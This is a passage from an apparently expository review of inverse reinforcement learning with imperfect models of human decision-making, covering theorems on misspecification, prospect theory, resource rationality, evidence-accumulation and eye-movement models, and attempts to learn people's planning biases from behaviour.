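They measured the error in the model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its predicted probability, averaged over what the person does. It is 0 for a perfect model, and about 0.09 if a customer orders A 80% of the time and the model predicts 60%. They measured the error in the reward function by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of its parameters, θ.

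The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any recorded actions, any assumed model and any error threshold above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than the threshold, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This error can be arbitrarily large if the reward parameters are unbounded.

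The proof constructs a hypothetical person whose bias affects the choices that happen to be recorded. Suppose people can set a dimmer switch anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). One person likes the dark but is irrationally drawn to a tiny range of settings right next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, this bias hardly changes their overall behaviour, and a model that omits it is nearly perfect. But if the only recorded choice falls inside that range, the system will infer that this person likes bright light.

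Such a person is logically possible but unlikely to cause trouble. The bias would have to appear in the actions that the system recorded, and the person would almost never choose a setting within such a narrow range.

Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem excludes cases like this. It requires the action probabilities to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve with a single peak, and the curve must bend by at least some amount c everywhere. Then:

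average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The system picks the θ under which its model fits best, so the model fits at least as well there as at the true θ. With plenty of data, the model's fit at the true θ falls short of perfect by exactly its KL divergence. Because the curve of fit against θ bends, the fit would drop by more than that far from the best θ, so the true θ must be close to the best one.

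The bound is linear in the divergence and applies to the squared error in θ, so halving the error may require cutting the divergence to a quarter of its value.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the single-peak condition with ice cream. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate becomes more rewarding. The condition seems natural for simple choices, but it can fail when people plan. On a three-by-three grid, they found a case where going up is the best move when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not when it is in between.

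The amount of bend also matters. When a person with β = 1 chooses between two options whose values differ by at most 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If the values can differ by as much as 5, the multiplier is about 300, because choices that are already nearly certain barely respond to a further change in reward. The behaviour of the driver who planned 7 steps ahead didn't respond to the reward at all, so no positive c exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

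Hong and colleagues also worked out limits on the divergence for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the limit is proportional to the difference between the person's discount factor and the assumed one. This is encouraging, but the limit can be very large even when the difference is small. For a grid like theirs, with five actions and rewards up to 3, confusing discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98 gives a limit of 500. By comparison, a model that gave a 1% chance to something the person always did would have a divergence of only 4.6.

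Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that real errors can be modest. On three simulated grids, a person could take a nearby reward of 1 or risk slipping into lava to reach a goal worth 3. The researchers made the person short-sighted, or overconfident about not slipping, while the system assumed noisy rationality. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour.

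The researchers then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's position from their flying. Because the game sets the goal, the researchers knew what the players wanted. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed near-perfect flying would put the pad in the wrong place. The inferred position steadily improved as the researchers replaced more of the near-perfect model with one trained on the players.

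However, the test was easy, because the system had only one number to infer and each intermediate model was a mixture of the near-perfect pilot and the players' real behaviour. Researchers improving a model of shoppers or patients would not have an accurate model of their behaviour to mix in.

### Which errors leave the preference intact

Skalse and Abate argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that no model of human behaviour will be completely free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out which errors do no harm when the system has unlimited data.

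Suppose a system assumes one model of behaviour while the person follows another. Skalse and Abate call the assumed model robust to this error if every reward function the system could infer is equivalent to the true one. They also require that the model give an equivalent reward function when it is correct, and that the person never do anything the model rules out.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies, which is enough for an assistant that can find and carry out the best policy. It can also mean that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the assistant cannot find or carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

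| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even if the model is correct |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best action is always the most likely one | Only a wrong β |

These results support the field's move from assuming perfect choice to assuming noisy rationality. A customer might order their favourite dish 55% of the time whether they like it slightly more or much more than the alternative. A system that wrongly assumes this customer is noisily rational will still identify the favourite.

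The condition is much less plausible for systematic biases, because they often make a worse action the most likely one. The canteen customer who overlooks B usually orders A. Alice the diner walks into the doughnut shop, and Alice the writer waits eight days out of nine. The theorem therefore protects against almost any kind of noise but not against the biases in these examples.

Noisy rationality still works with a wrong β because the theorem lets rewards take any scale, so the error only rescales them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that if a reward function close to the true one would explain an expert's behaviour, the inferred rewards transfer to new settings about as well as the expert's own. A wrong β does harm when the rewards have a fixed scale, as in Chan and colleagues' 64 candidates, or when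 data are scarce.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate's most surprising result is that none of the standard models is robust to even the smallest error in the discount factor.

They explain this with a choice between going straight to the end of a task and passing through an intermediate step. Suppose a training course costs someone 91 now and brings a benefit of 100 a year later. With a discount factor of 0.92, the benefit is worth 92 today, so the course is worth taking. With a discount factor of 0.90, it is worth 90, and the course isn't worth taking. If the person's discount factor is 0.92 but a system assumes 0.90, the system has to explain their enrolment some other way, perhaps by inferring a benefit of 102. At a discount factor of 0.90, the course is then worth taking under the inferred reward function but not under the true one.

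A smaller error can have the same effect if the stakes are higher. If the cost is 1,839 and the benefit is 2,000, the course is worth taking at a discount factor of 0.92 but not at 0.919. The cost and the discounted benefit nearly cancel out, so a tiny change in discounting decides which is bigger.

Errors about how the world works can be just as serious. A person who steps to the right on ice may go straight or slip diagonally forwards or backwards, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for slipping diagonally to the right, which also averages 1. If each function gives the opposite reward for the same movement to the left, the two produce identical behaviour on ice. On dry ground, where nobody slips, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

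It is hard to get an accurate discount factor for a person. Published estimates vary widely, and people may not have a constant discount factor at all. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that if people discount hyperbolically, their behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the correct optimal policy.

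These theorems treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish a trivial difference from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between them instead. Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to a standard length, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are almost unrelated. A small distance guarantees that a system acting on the inferred reward function can't do much worse by the true one.

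The standard models still cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error, however small, in the discount factor or in the assumptions about how the world works.

Skalse and Abate also considered small changes in behaviour of any kind. They proved that if a model changes smoothly with the reward function, as noisy rationality does, it cannot guarantee any distance below 1. For example, suppose two office workers are almost indifferent between tea and coffee, but one chooses tea slightly more than half the time and the other slightly less. They behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences, so a very small error can lead a system to confuse them.

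This seems harmless here, since neither worker cares much which drink they get. But near-even choices can also come from someone who cares a great deal and chooses unreliably. An exhausted patient might choose between two treatments about as evenly as an indifferent office worker chooses between drinks.

### Possible errors and likely errors

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask whether a model guarantees a good answer for every reward function a person could have, so a single counterexample makes it fail. Hong and colleagues bound the average error, assuming that the data identify one reward function and that behaviour responds steadily to it.

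The error caused by a wrong model therefore depends heavily on how many reward functions the system has to consider. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the pad was unknown, so the system could not explain a crash by inferring a large reward and a large penalty that nearly cancelled out. Similarly, a system that already knows what the training course costs and pays has much less scope to go wrong. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is not excluded. They also suggest analysing how likely large errors are, instead of whether they can occur.

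They are less convinced by Hong and colleagues' assumptions. In most real problems, many reward functions fit the data equally well. The distance between parameters can also mislead, because doubling every reward changes the parameters without changing any preference, while reversing very small rewards barely changes the parameters but completely changes the preferences. And nobody has shown that strong log-concavity usually holds for people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that most work on human error also assumes a person's policy stays the same over time. People get better at what they practise, so a model that was accurate last month may no longer be.

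Chan and colleagues' simulations show that restricting the possible reward functions isn't enough if the model of behaviour is badly wrong. Their robot had only 64 candidates in one experiment and 4 in the other, and it could still do worse than if it had learned nothing. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a small error only when the model is nearly right. Treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy is too large a mistake for that guarantee to apply.

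Hong and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep improving models of people, since better models should lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate recommend inspecting inferred reward functions before using them, combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and designing assistants that allow for errors in the reward function. Both approaches need evidence about how real people depart from noisy rationality, which simulated people cannot provide.

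## Gambles and snacks: how cognitive science models limited and noisy decisions

Psychologists have studied how people depart from noisy rationality mostly by giving them simple choices in the laboratory, such as which of two gambles to play or which of two snacks to eat. These tasks are artificial, but the researcher knows exactly which options each person had and can repeat the choice with small changes.

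When engineers ask for the latest model of human behaviour, ready to build into an automated system, Ho and Griffiths reply that no such model exists. Research on gambles has mostly made forward models more accurate, while a theory called resource rationality aims to make them work in untested situations.

### Stopping at the first good option

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people cannot meet the usual ideal of rational choice, because nobody has the time or memory to compare every option on every possible outcome. Under his alternative, bounded rationality, a good decision rule must suit both the mind's limits and the setting where people use it. One such rule is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of a person offered seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second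 gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

The choice shows only that the first gamble fell short of the person's standard and the second met it. An observer who assumes that the person compared all seven gambles will instead infer that they preferred the second to each of the others. The person would have made the same choice even if the seventh gamble had guaranteed $50, and a noisy-rational model would then have implied that they cared little about money or chose almost at random.

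This resembles the mistake about the shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts, but satisficing also predicts when the mistake will happen, because the choice depends on the order of the options. An observer still has to know how high the person set the standard, and why. Someone who stops at $5.50 may have modest wants or may just be in a hurry.

### Gains, losses and small chances

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, which replaces both the values and the probabilities with subjective versions:

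V = Σ w(p) × v(x)

Here x is a gain or loss measured from a reference point, which is often what the person has now, and p is its probability. A common form of the value function is:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

If λ is more than 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. If α is less than 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. A common form of the probability-weighting function is:

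w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the person uses the true probabilities. When γ is 0.6, the person treats a 1% chance as if it were about 6%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 99% chance as 91%. Giving too much weight to small chances can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

Suppose a coin flip pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails, for an average gain of $25, and a person turns down such flips 80% of the time. A risk-neutral observer assumes that only the average matters. If β is 1 and θ is the value of a dollar, the noisy-rational formula gives 25θ = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so θ is −0.055. This would mean that the person prefers to have less money. If the observer rules out negative values, the best estimate is 0, and a shopping assistant that used it would ignore prices.

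If the observer instead assumes that losses count double (λ = 2) and keeps α at 1, the flip is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25 dollars to the person. The same refusals now give a θ of +0.055. The probability weights would not change the sign, since both outcomes are equally likely. The observer now concludes that the person values money and dislikes losing it.

Prospect theory predicts the refusals but leaves open whether loss aversion reflects what people want or is a mistake. Someone who would be very upset to lose $100 may be right to refuse. But 100 such flips would gain $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of an overall loss. A person who refused them one at a time might later wish they had taken them all. An assistant managing that person's savings has to decide whether to give each loss as much extra weight as they do.

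How a researcher asks the question also affects the answer. In *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, participants were close to risk-neutral when they bid for gambles but risk-averse when they chose between them. They also looked more at the amounts when bidding and more at the probabilities when choosing. A system that learned from their bids would therefore infer a different attitude to risk from one that learned from the same people's choices.

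### Nearly ten thousand choice problems

For a long time, researchers had too little data to tell theories of risky choice apart. As Ho and Griffiths recount, entrants to a 2015 prediction competition had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won.

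For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. Participants received payment for one of their choices, picked at random.

The researchers then trained neural networks constrained to follow particular theories. One network could learn any utility function for money but had to multiply it by the true probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. Another could also learn any probability-weighting function, as in prospect theory. A network without either restriction used every number describing both gambles to predict the chance that people would choose each one. The researchers trained the networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others.

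| What the model assumed | Problems on which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned value and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| A mixture of simple theories | 84.15% |
| No particular theory | 84.81% |

None of 21 other published theories did better than prospect theory. The learned functions resembled those theorists had proposed, with diminishing value for extra money and a difference between gains and losses. But people overweighted small chances much less than researchers usually assume when they apply prospect theory, partly because the classic studies had used a narrower range of gambles.

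The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. To find out how this dependence works, Peterson and colleagues built the mixture model in the table. It has two utility functions, only one of which is loss-averse, and two weighting functions, only one of which exaggerates small chances. Small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the functions. The best predictors of which utility function the model used were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied.

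This is a problem for inferring a reward function. If a $100 loss counts double beside one gamble but not beside another, no single value for that loss fits both cases. A designer could treat the other gamble's effect as an error and look for a stable underlying value, or accept that people care about what they might have had, as people who feel regret do. Both interpretations can make the same predictions.

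Choices are easier to interpret when every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other. For these, the mixture model used a fixed probability that people would pick the better gamble. Hardly anyone would defend picking the worse one, so a system would need only a very mild normative assumption to treat that choice as a mistake.

The networks mostly describe the average participant, but Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture model to individuals. Its mean squared error on a person's unseen choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. The improvement is not large for an assistant that serves one person at a time.

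A model that predicts choices better may also fail to explain them in a usable way. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes a buyer who looks at many yes-or-no features of a car, such as whether it is electric or white, and accepts any car with enough of the features they care about. A computer can quickly find numerical weights that predict the purchases. But finding a plain list of the features the buyer cares about is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in every case as the number of features grows.

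Researchers have extended this approach beyond gambles. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. Again, a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. Others have trained language models on the combined records of many psychology experiments.

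All of these are forward models, but only some can be inverted to infer what a person wants. The unrestricted network for gambles predicts a choice from the payoffs and probabilities. It has no representation of what the person wants, so there is nothing to infer with Bayes' rule. The prospect-theory network is slightly less accurate, but it has a separate value function, which an inverse model can estimate for each person.

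### Thinking as a cost

Data on gambles may not help to predict how someone will choose a flat or plan a holiday. Resource rationality tries to predict people's biases in new situations from the limits of their minds. It keeps the idea that people do the best they can, but counts thinking as one of the costs. In a simplified form of Lieder and Griffiths's formula, the best mental strategy h for a decision is the one that maximises:

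E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

The candidates for h are the strategies a human brain can carry out. The cost is the time and mental effort a strategy uses, valued by what the person could otherwise have done with them. Lieder and Griffiths think people do not have to solve this equation for every decision, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found most of the strategies.

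Anchoring on an irrelevant number is one bias that follows from this formula. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) models estimation as a chain of small adjustments to a first guess. If the chain ran for long enough, the first guess would no longer affect the answer, but the answer becomes reasonably accurate much earlier. When time is valuable, it is best to stop while the answer is still biased towards the first guess.

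Suppose a shopper sees the number 50 before she makes an offer for a bottle of wine that is worth $20 to her. She starts at $50, and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. If every dollar of error costs her a dollar, and she values the time and effort of each adjustment at $1.50, she should stop when the next adjustment would gain her less than $1.50. That happens after seven adjustments, at about $26. If she is in a hurry and values the time and effort at $4, she should stop after two, at about $39. A real shopper does not know the size of the gap, but experience could teach her roughly how long to keep adjusting.

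Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this prediction in two experiments. People adjusted less when they had more to lose by taking time, and adjusted more when they had more to lose by making errors. This held whether they had produced the starting number themselves or the researchers had supplied it. A system that knew the starting number and these potential losses could therefore infer a value of $20 from an offer of $26.

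Resource rationality can also explain some of the randomness that β describes. Suppose one of two levers pays out each time, and 70% of the time it is the left one. Always pulling the left lever wins 70% of the time, but people often pull it only about 70% of the time, which wins just 58%. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Vul and colleagues in which people do this because they imagine a single outcome before each choice. Imagining only one outcome makes the best use of time if acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining.

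Higher stakes make it worth imagining more outcomes, and in experiments people choose the better option more consistently as the payments rise. A system that estimates β from trivial choices may therefore underestimate how reliably the same person chooses well when the stakes are high.

### Can the costs explain anything?

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, object that Lieder and Griffiths's approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers whose predictions turn out wrong to revise their assumptions about which mental operations people use and the mental resources each one uses, then try again. With enough freedom to revise these assumptions, a researcher could make almost any behaviour look like the best use of a limited mind.

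The freedom to choose the cost of each adjustment matters even more when the aim is to infer what someone wants, because an observer can then explain the same behaviour with different values. The shopper's offer of $26 fits a bottle worth $20 to her if each adjustment costs $1.50. It also fits a bottle worth only $10 to her if each adjustment costs $4, since she would then stop after four adjustments.

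The main reply is that researchers should get independent evidence about the costs, by measuring or deliberately changing them. The anchoring experiments did this by varying the costs of time and error. The theory has also predicted behaviour that nobody had described before. In one task, participants clicked on boxes to uncover the payoffs of several bets. A computer search for the best strategy under assumed costs produced an unfamiliar rule for small bets in which one outcome is much more likely than the rest. The rule is to check only the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet where the payoff is high enough. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in a follow-up experiment used the rule in just those problems.

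This counters the objection that the theory can only fit behaviour after the fact, but it does not show that people always use the best strategy. In studies of planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, but they matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time. The 86% figure may be close enough for predicting how well people will do. An inverse model, however, has to interpret individual steps, and it may wrongly treat a departure from the best strategy as evidence about what the person wants.

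Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had hoped that an assumption of this kind would make planners such as the anti-rational one implausible from the start. It probably does, because deliberately choosing the worst option is a poor use of mental effort. But as the wine example shows, the assumption can still lead to serious errors about ordinary people unless the observer knows how much effort thinking takes them.

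Using the theory to separate wants from limits also requires a normative assumption. The formula seems to imply that an assistant with ample computing power should pursue u and ignore the person's effort of thinking. This makes sense if the shopper stopped adjusting because she was tired, but less sense if she likes to buy wine on impulse, since saving effort is then part of what she wants. In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) finds resource rationality convincing as a method for studying the mind, but not as a standard for how people ought to think.

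### What a quick choice reveals

People choosing between gambles are told the payoffs and probabilities, but people choosing between snacks have to work out how much they want each one, which takes time. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes a well-known experiment by Krajbich and colleagues in which participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. They then chose between pairs of the snacks while the researchers recorded their eye movements.

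The usual explanation of such choices is evidence accumulation. In the drift-diffusion model, the best-known version, a person gathers many small, noisy impressions of which snack is better, and the model adds them up in a running total that starts at 0. At each moment, the total changes by an amount that depends on the difference in value between the snacks, plus random noise. The person chooses snack A if the total reaches a threshold a, and snack B if it reaches −a.

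If the average movement per second equals the difference in value, ΔU, and the noise has a variance of 1 per second, the model implies:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aΔU))

average time = (a/ΔU) × tanh(aΔU)

The formula for the choice is the noisy-rational one, with β equal to 2a. Evidence accumulation therefore gives β a psychological meaning. A person who waits for more evidence has a higher threshold and chooses the better option more reliably, while someone in a hurry has a lower one. The formula for the time is new information, which the noisy-rational model does not use. With a threshold of 2, the two formulas give:

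| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better snack | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |
| 1 | 98% | 1.9 seconds |
| 2 | 99.97% | 1.0 second |
| 4 | Over 99.9999% | 0.5 seconds |

In the last two rows, a person would take the worse snack about once in 3,000 choices in one case and once in nine million in the other, so no practical number of choices could show which preference was stronger. But the average decision time falls by half, which an observer could notice after a few choices. Decision times therefore partly solve the problem Chan and colleagues found with perfect choosers, whose actions may reveal nothing about how much they care.

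Response times are also ambiguous, because a slow choice can result from caution or from a weak preference. A person with a threshold of 4 and a difference in value of 2 takes 2.0 seconds on average, almost the same as a person with a threshold of 2 and a difference of 1. The observer has to estimate each person's threshold from many choices and allow for distraction and the time it takes to press a button.

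Bogacz and colleagues worked out which threshold would earn the most reward per second in simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right. According to Lieder and Griffiths, later comparisons found that people wait for more evidence than this threshold requires. A system that assumed people used the best threshold would therefore mistake some of this extra caution for indifference.

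The drift-diffusion model also does not explain where the values of the snacks come from. If a dieter grabs a doughnut in half a second, the model would suggest a very strong preference for doughnuts. The speed is good evidence of how attractive the doughnut was at that moment, but it cannot show whether the dieter was giving in to temptation.

### Where people look

Eye movements can reveal preferences between options a person did not choose. Suppose someone picks crisps from a tray that also holds an apple and a chocolate bar. The choice alone does not show which of the other two they liked more. If they glanced once at the apple but looked back and forth between the crisps and the chocolate, they probably liked the chocolate more than the apple.

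Ho and Griffiths describe a model that formalizes this reasoning for choices among three snacks. Each moment spent looking at a snack gives the person one noisy sample of its value. Deciding where to look next and when to stop is then an MDP whose actions are mental. Under the best policy, people spend more time looking at snacks they value highly, because those matter for the final choice. Real participants also do this.

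Where people look may also affect what they choose. Krajbich and colleagues found that participants more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated both snacks equally. To explain this, they proposed a version of the drift-diffusion model in which the running total moves faster towards whichever snack the person is looking at. For example, a snack might count for only half its value while the person looks at the other one. If snacks A and B are both worth 4, the total then moves towards A at a rate of 2 while the person looks at A, and towards B at the same rate while they look at B. A bright wrapper that draws people's attention could therefore lead them to buy a snack more often without making them want it more.

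*An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* cites evidence that looking influences choices directly. But in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed data from several snack experiments and found that two predictions of the attention model failed. One was that the last look predicts the choice better when both snacks are valuable. A model in which people look at a snack because they have already chosen it explained these results better, although it missed other patterns. The researchers concluded that eye movements probably reflect processes both before and after the decision.

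If looking at the crisps for longer made the person choose them, a system that infers what people want should treat the choice as weaker evidence that the person likes crisps. If the person had already decided and was just looking at what they were about to pick up, the system has no reason to discount the choice.

Eye movements can help predict choices, although their role is disputed. In *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, the last place people looked alone predicted 67.3% of their choices between gambles. *The formation of preference in risky choice* found that people were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a gamble if they had looked at it more often than the alternative, rather than less often, after controlling for the gambles' expected utilities. A machine might be able to use such cues to infer what someone prefers, although *How Decision Process Information Shapes Inferences*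 (Gopnarayan, 2025) suggests that they may be too complex for people to use in this way.

### Training a network to run the model backwards

Given the value of each snack, a model of eye movements can easily simulate where a person looks and what they choose. Inferring the values from recorded looks is harder, because an exact calculation would have to cover every sequence of hidden impressions that could have produced those looks. A neural network could learn to infer the values directly, but it would need far more recordings than most laboratories have.

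Russek, Callaway and Griffiths (2023), in *Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations*, supplied the missing data by using the forward model to simulate people with known preferences choosing between foods. They trained a network to infer those preferences from the simulated eye movements, then trained the network further on the smaller set of real recordings, in which people had also reported how much they liked each food. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions*, had used cognitive models in a similar way to help networks learn to predict choices between gambles from small sets of human data.

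The network could recover the preferences behind the simulated eye movements, and the simulated data could also help it predict what real people reported. The gain over using the choice alone was slight. But the network could make its prediction before the person had chosen, so an assistant could use it to offer help during a decision.

The method handles a difficult calculation, but it still needs a good forward model. If the simulated people look at what they are considering and real people look at what they have already chosen, the network will learn to interpret gaze incorrectly. Real recordings can correct some of this, but Russek and colleagues used people's own ratings as the standard, which assumes that the ratings reflect what people want. That is probably fair for snacks, but for a decision about smoking or a career, what people report may be as hard to interpret as what they do.

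### When people know someone is watching

Ho and Griffiths use "inverse model" for both the way people interpret one another and a machine's method of inference. A designer needs to understand both, because people may act differently when they know someone is trying to interpret their actions.

In one experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, participants crossed a coloured grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. They knew which colours were safe and which lost them 2 points a tile. Some participants only had to do the task, while others also had to show an anonymous observer which tiles were good or bad. The same IRL algorithm estimated the tiles' values more accurately from the behaviour of the second group.

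Someone who only wants to reach the goal may take a direct route that reveals little about most of the colours. Someone who is trying to show which colours are safe can step onto a safe colour they didn't need to cross, or make an obvious detour around an unsafe one. If a system assumes that this person is just trying to reach the goal, it may infer from the extra steps that they enjoy walking on the safe colour. Its forward model therefore has to include what people believe about the system.

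## Estimating people's planning limits from their behaviour

A designer who doesn't know which biases people have could try to learn them from data by estimating the planner and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two, so any such method needs a further assumption.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad attempt to learn a planner without choosing a type of bias in advance.

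### A neural network as the planner

Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers are modelled on the repeated updates that solve the Bellman equation. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the researchers know the reward function, they can gradually adjust the network until its policy matches the person's, and if they know the planner instead, they can adjust the reward function in the same way.

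Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar settings, so a single network had to fit the behaviour on every map. This doesn't rule out an anti-rational person with the opposite wants. They therefore added one of two further assumptions:

- The researchers know the reward function for some tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and the researchers use it to infer the rewards in the others.
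- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour. Small changes to a perfect planner are unlikely to turn it into one that does everything backwards.

They tested both versions on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that their moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version, making twelve people in all. Because the true rewards were known, they could score each inferred reward function by the true reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on it, as a share of the maximum.

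| What the network's planner was based on | Average score |
|---|---|
| A perfect planner | 67.0% |
| A noisily rational planner | 79.7% |
| The person's behaviour, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| The person's behaviour, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| The person's behaviour, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but all five rows use the neural network, which only approximates good planning. A designer who assumes perfect planning can calculate the plans exactly. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy lowered performance far more than learning the biases raised it, and that better neural planners might make the idea practical.

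Their detailed results support learning more strongly than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner beat both learned planners for all six people without noise, including the five whose biases it ignored. But it scored only 8.7% for the noisy version of the perfect planner, and its average over all twelve people was 71.9%, well below the learned planners' averages. Much of the benefit of learning therefore seems to have come from handling noise. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have handled it too, but Shah and colleagues did not report testing one.

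A method could also make mistakes on these grids and still score well. Rohin Shah told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that a good score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A person who takes a foolish route to that square still reveals where it is.

Knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected. It raised the score for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters from about 76% to 99%, but the other ten people averaged about 88% with or without it.

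### The best predictor recovered almost nothing

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted people's moves after the walls of a grid had changed but the rewards had not. For the person who planned perfectly, the results were:

| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network with neither assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Network starting from a perfect planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
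| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Ranking the methods by how well they predict behaviour gives the reverse of ranking them by how well they recover what the person wants. The exact planner's low accuracy is partly harmless, because many squares have several equally good moves and a person can take any of them. The first row is more worrying, because a network free to adjust both the planner and the rewards predicted behaviour well, even on new maps, but its rewards were useless as a guide to what the person wanted. A researcher with data from real people could check only the predictions, and so would have chosen this method.

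Shah later came to doubt that learning biases in this way would matter much for making very capable AI safe. In an interview, Shah described an assistant that would learn what people want mostly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them. Observed behaviour would be only a small part of its evidence.

### Estimating how far ahead people look

Later researchers have mostly assumed they know how people plan and estimated only how much planning each person does, rather than trying to learn the whole planner.

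Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assumed that everyone runs the same step-by-step algorithm but stops after a different number of steps. They inferred this number together with the person's goal. The method matched or outperformed noisy-rational models at inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring speakers' meanings from their words, and predicting moves in human chess games. Inferred step counts also tended to be higher for stronger chess players, which suggests that they reflect something real about how people think. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a similar approach to limits on attention, inferring from people's actions what they tend to notice or overlook.

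A single planning depth per person is still too simple if people look further ahead in some situations than in others. Time pressure can shorten people's plans, for example, and the prospect of a large loss can stop them from thinking any further along a path. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning depth change from moment to moment.

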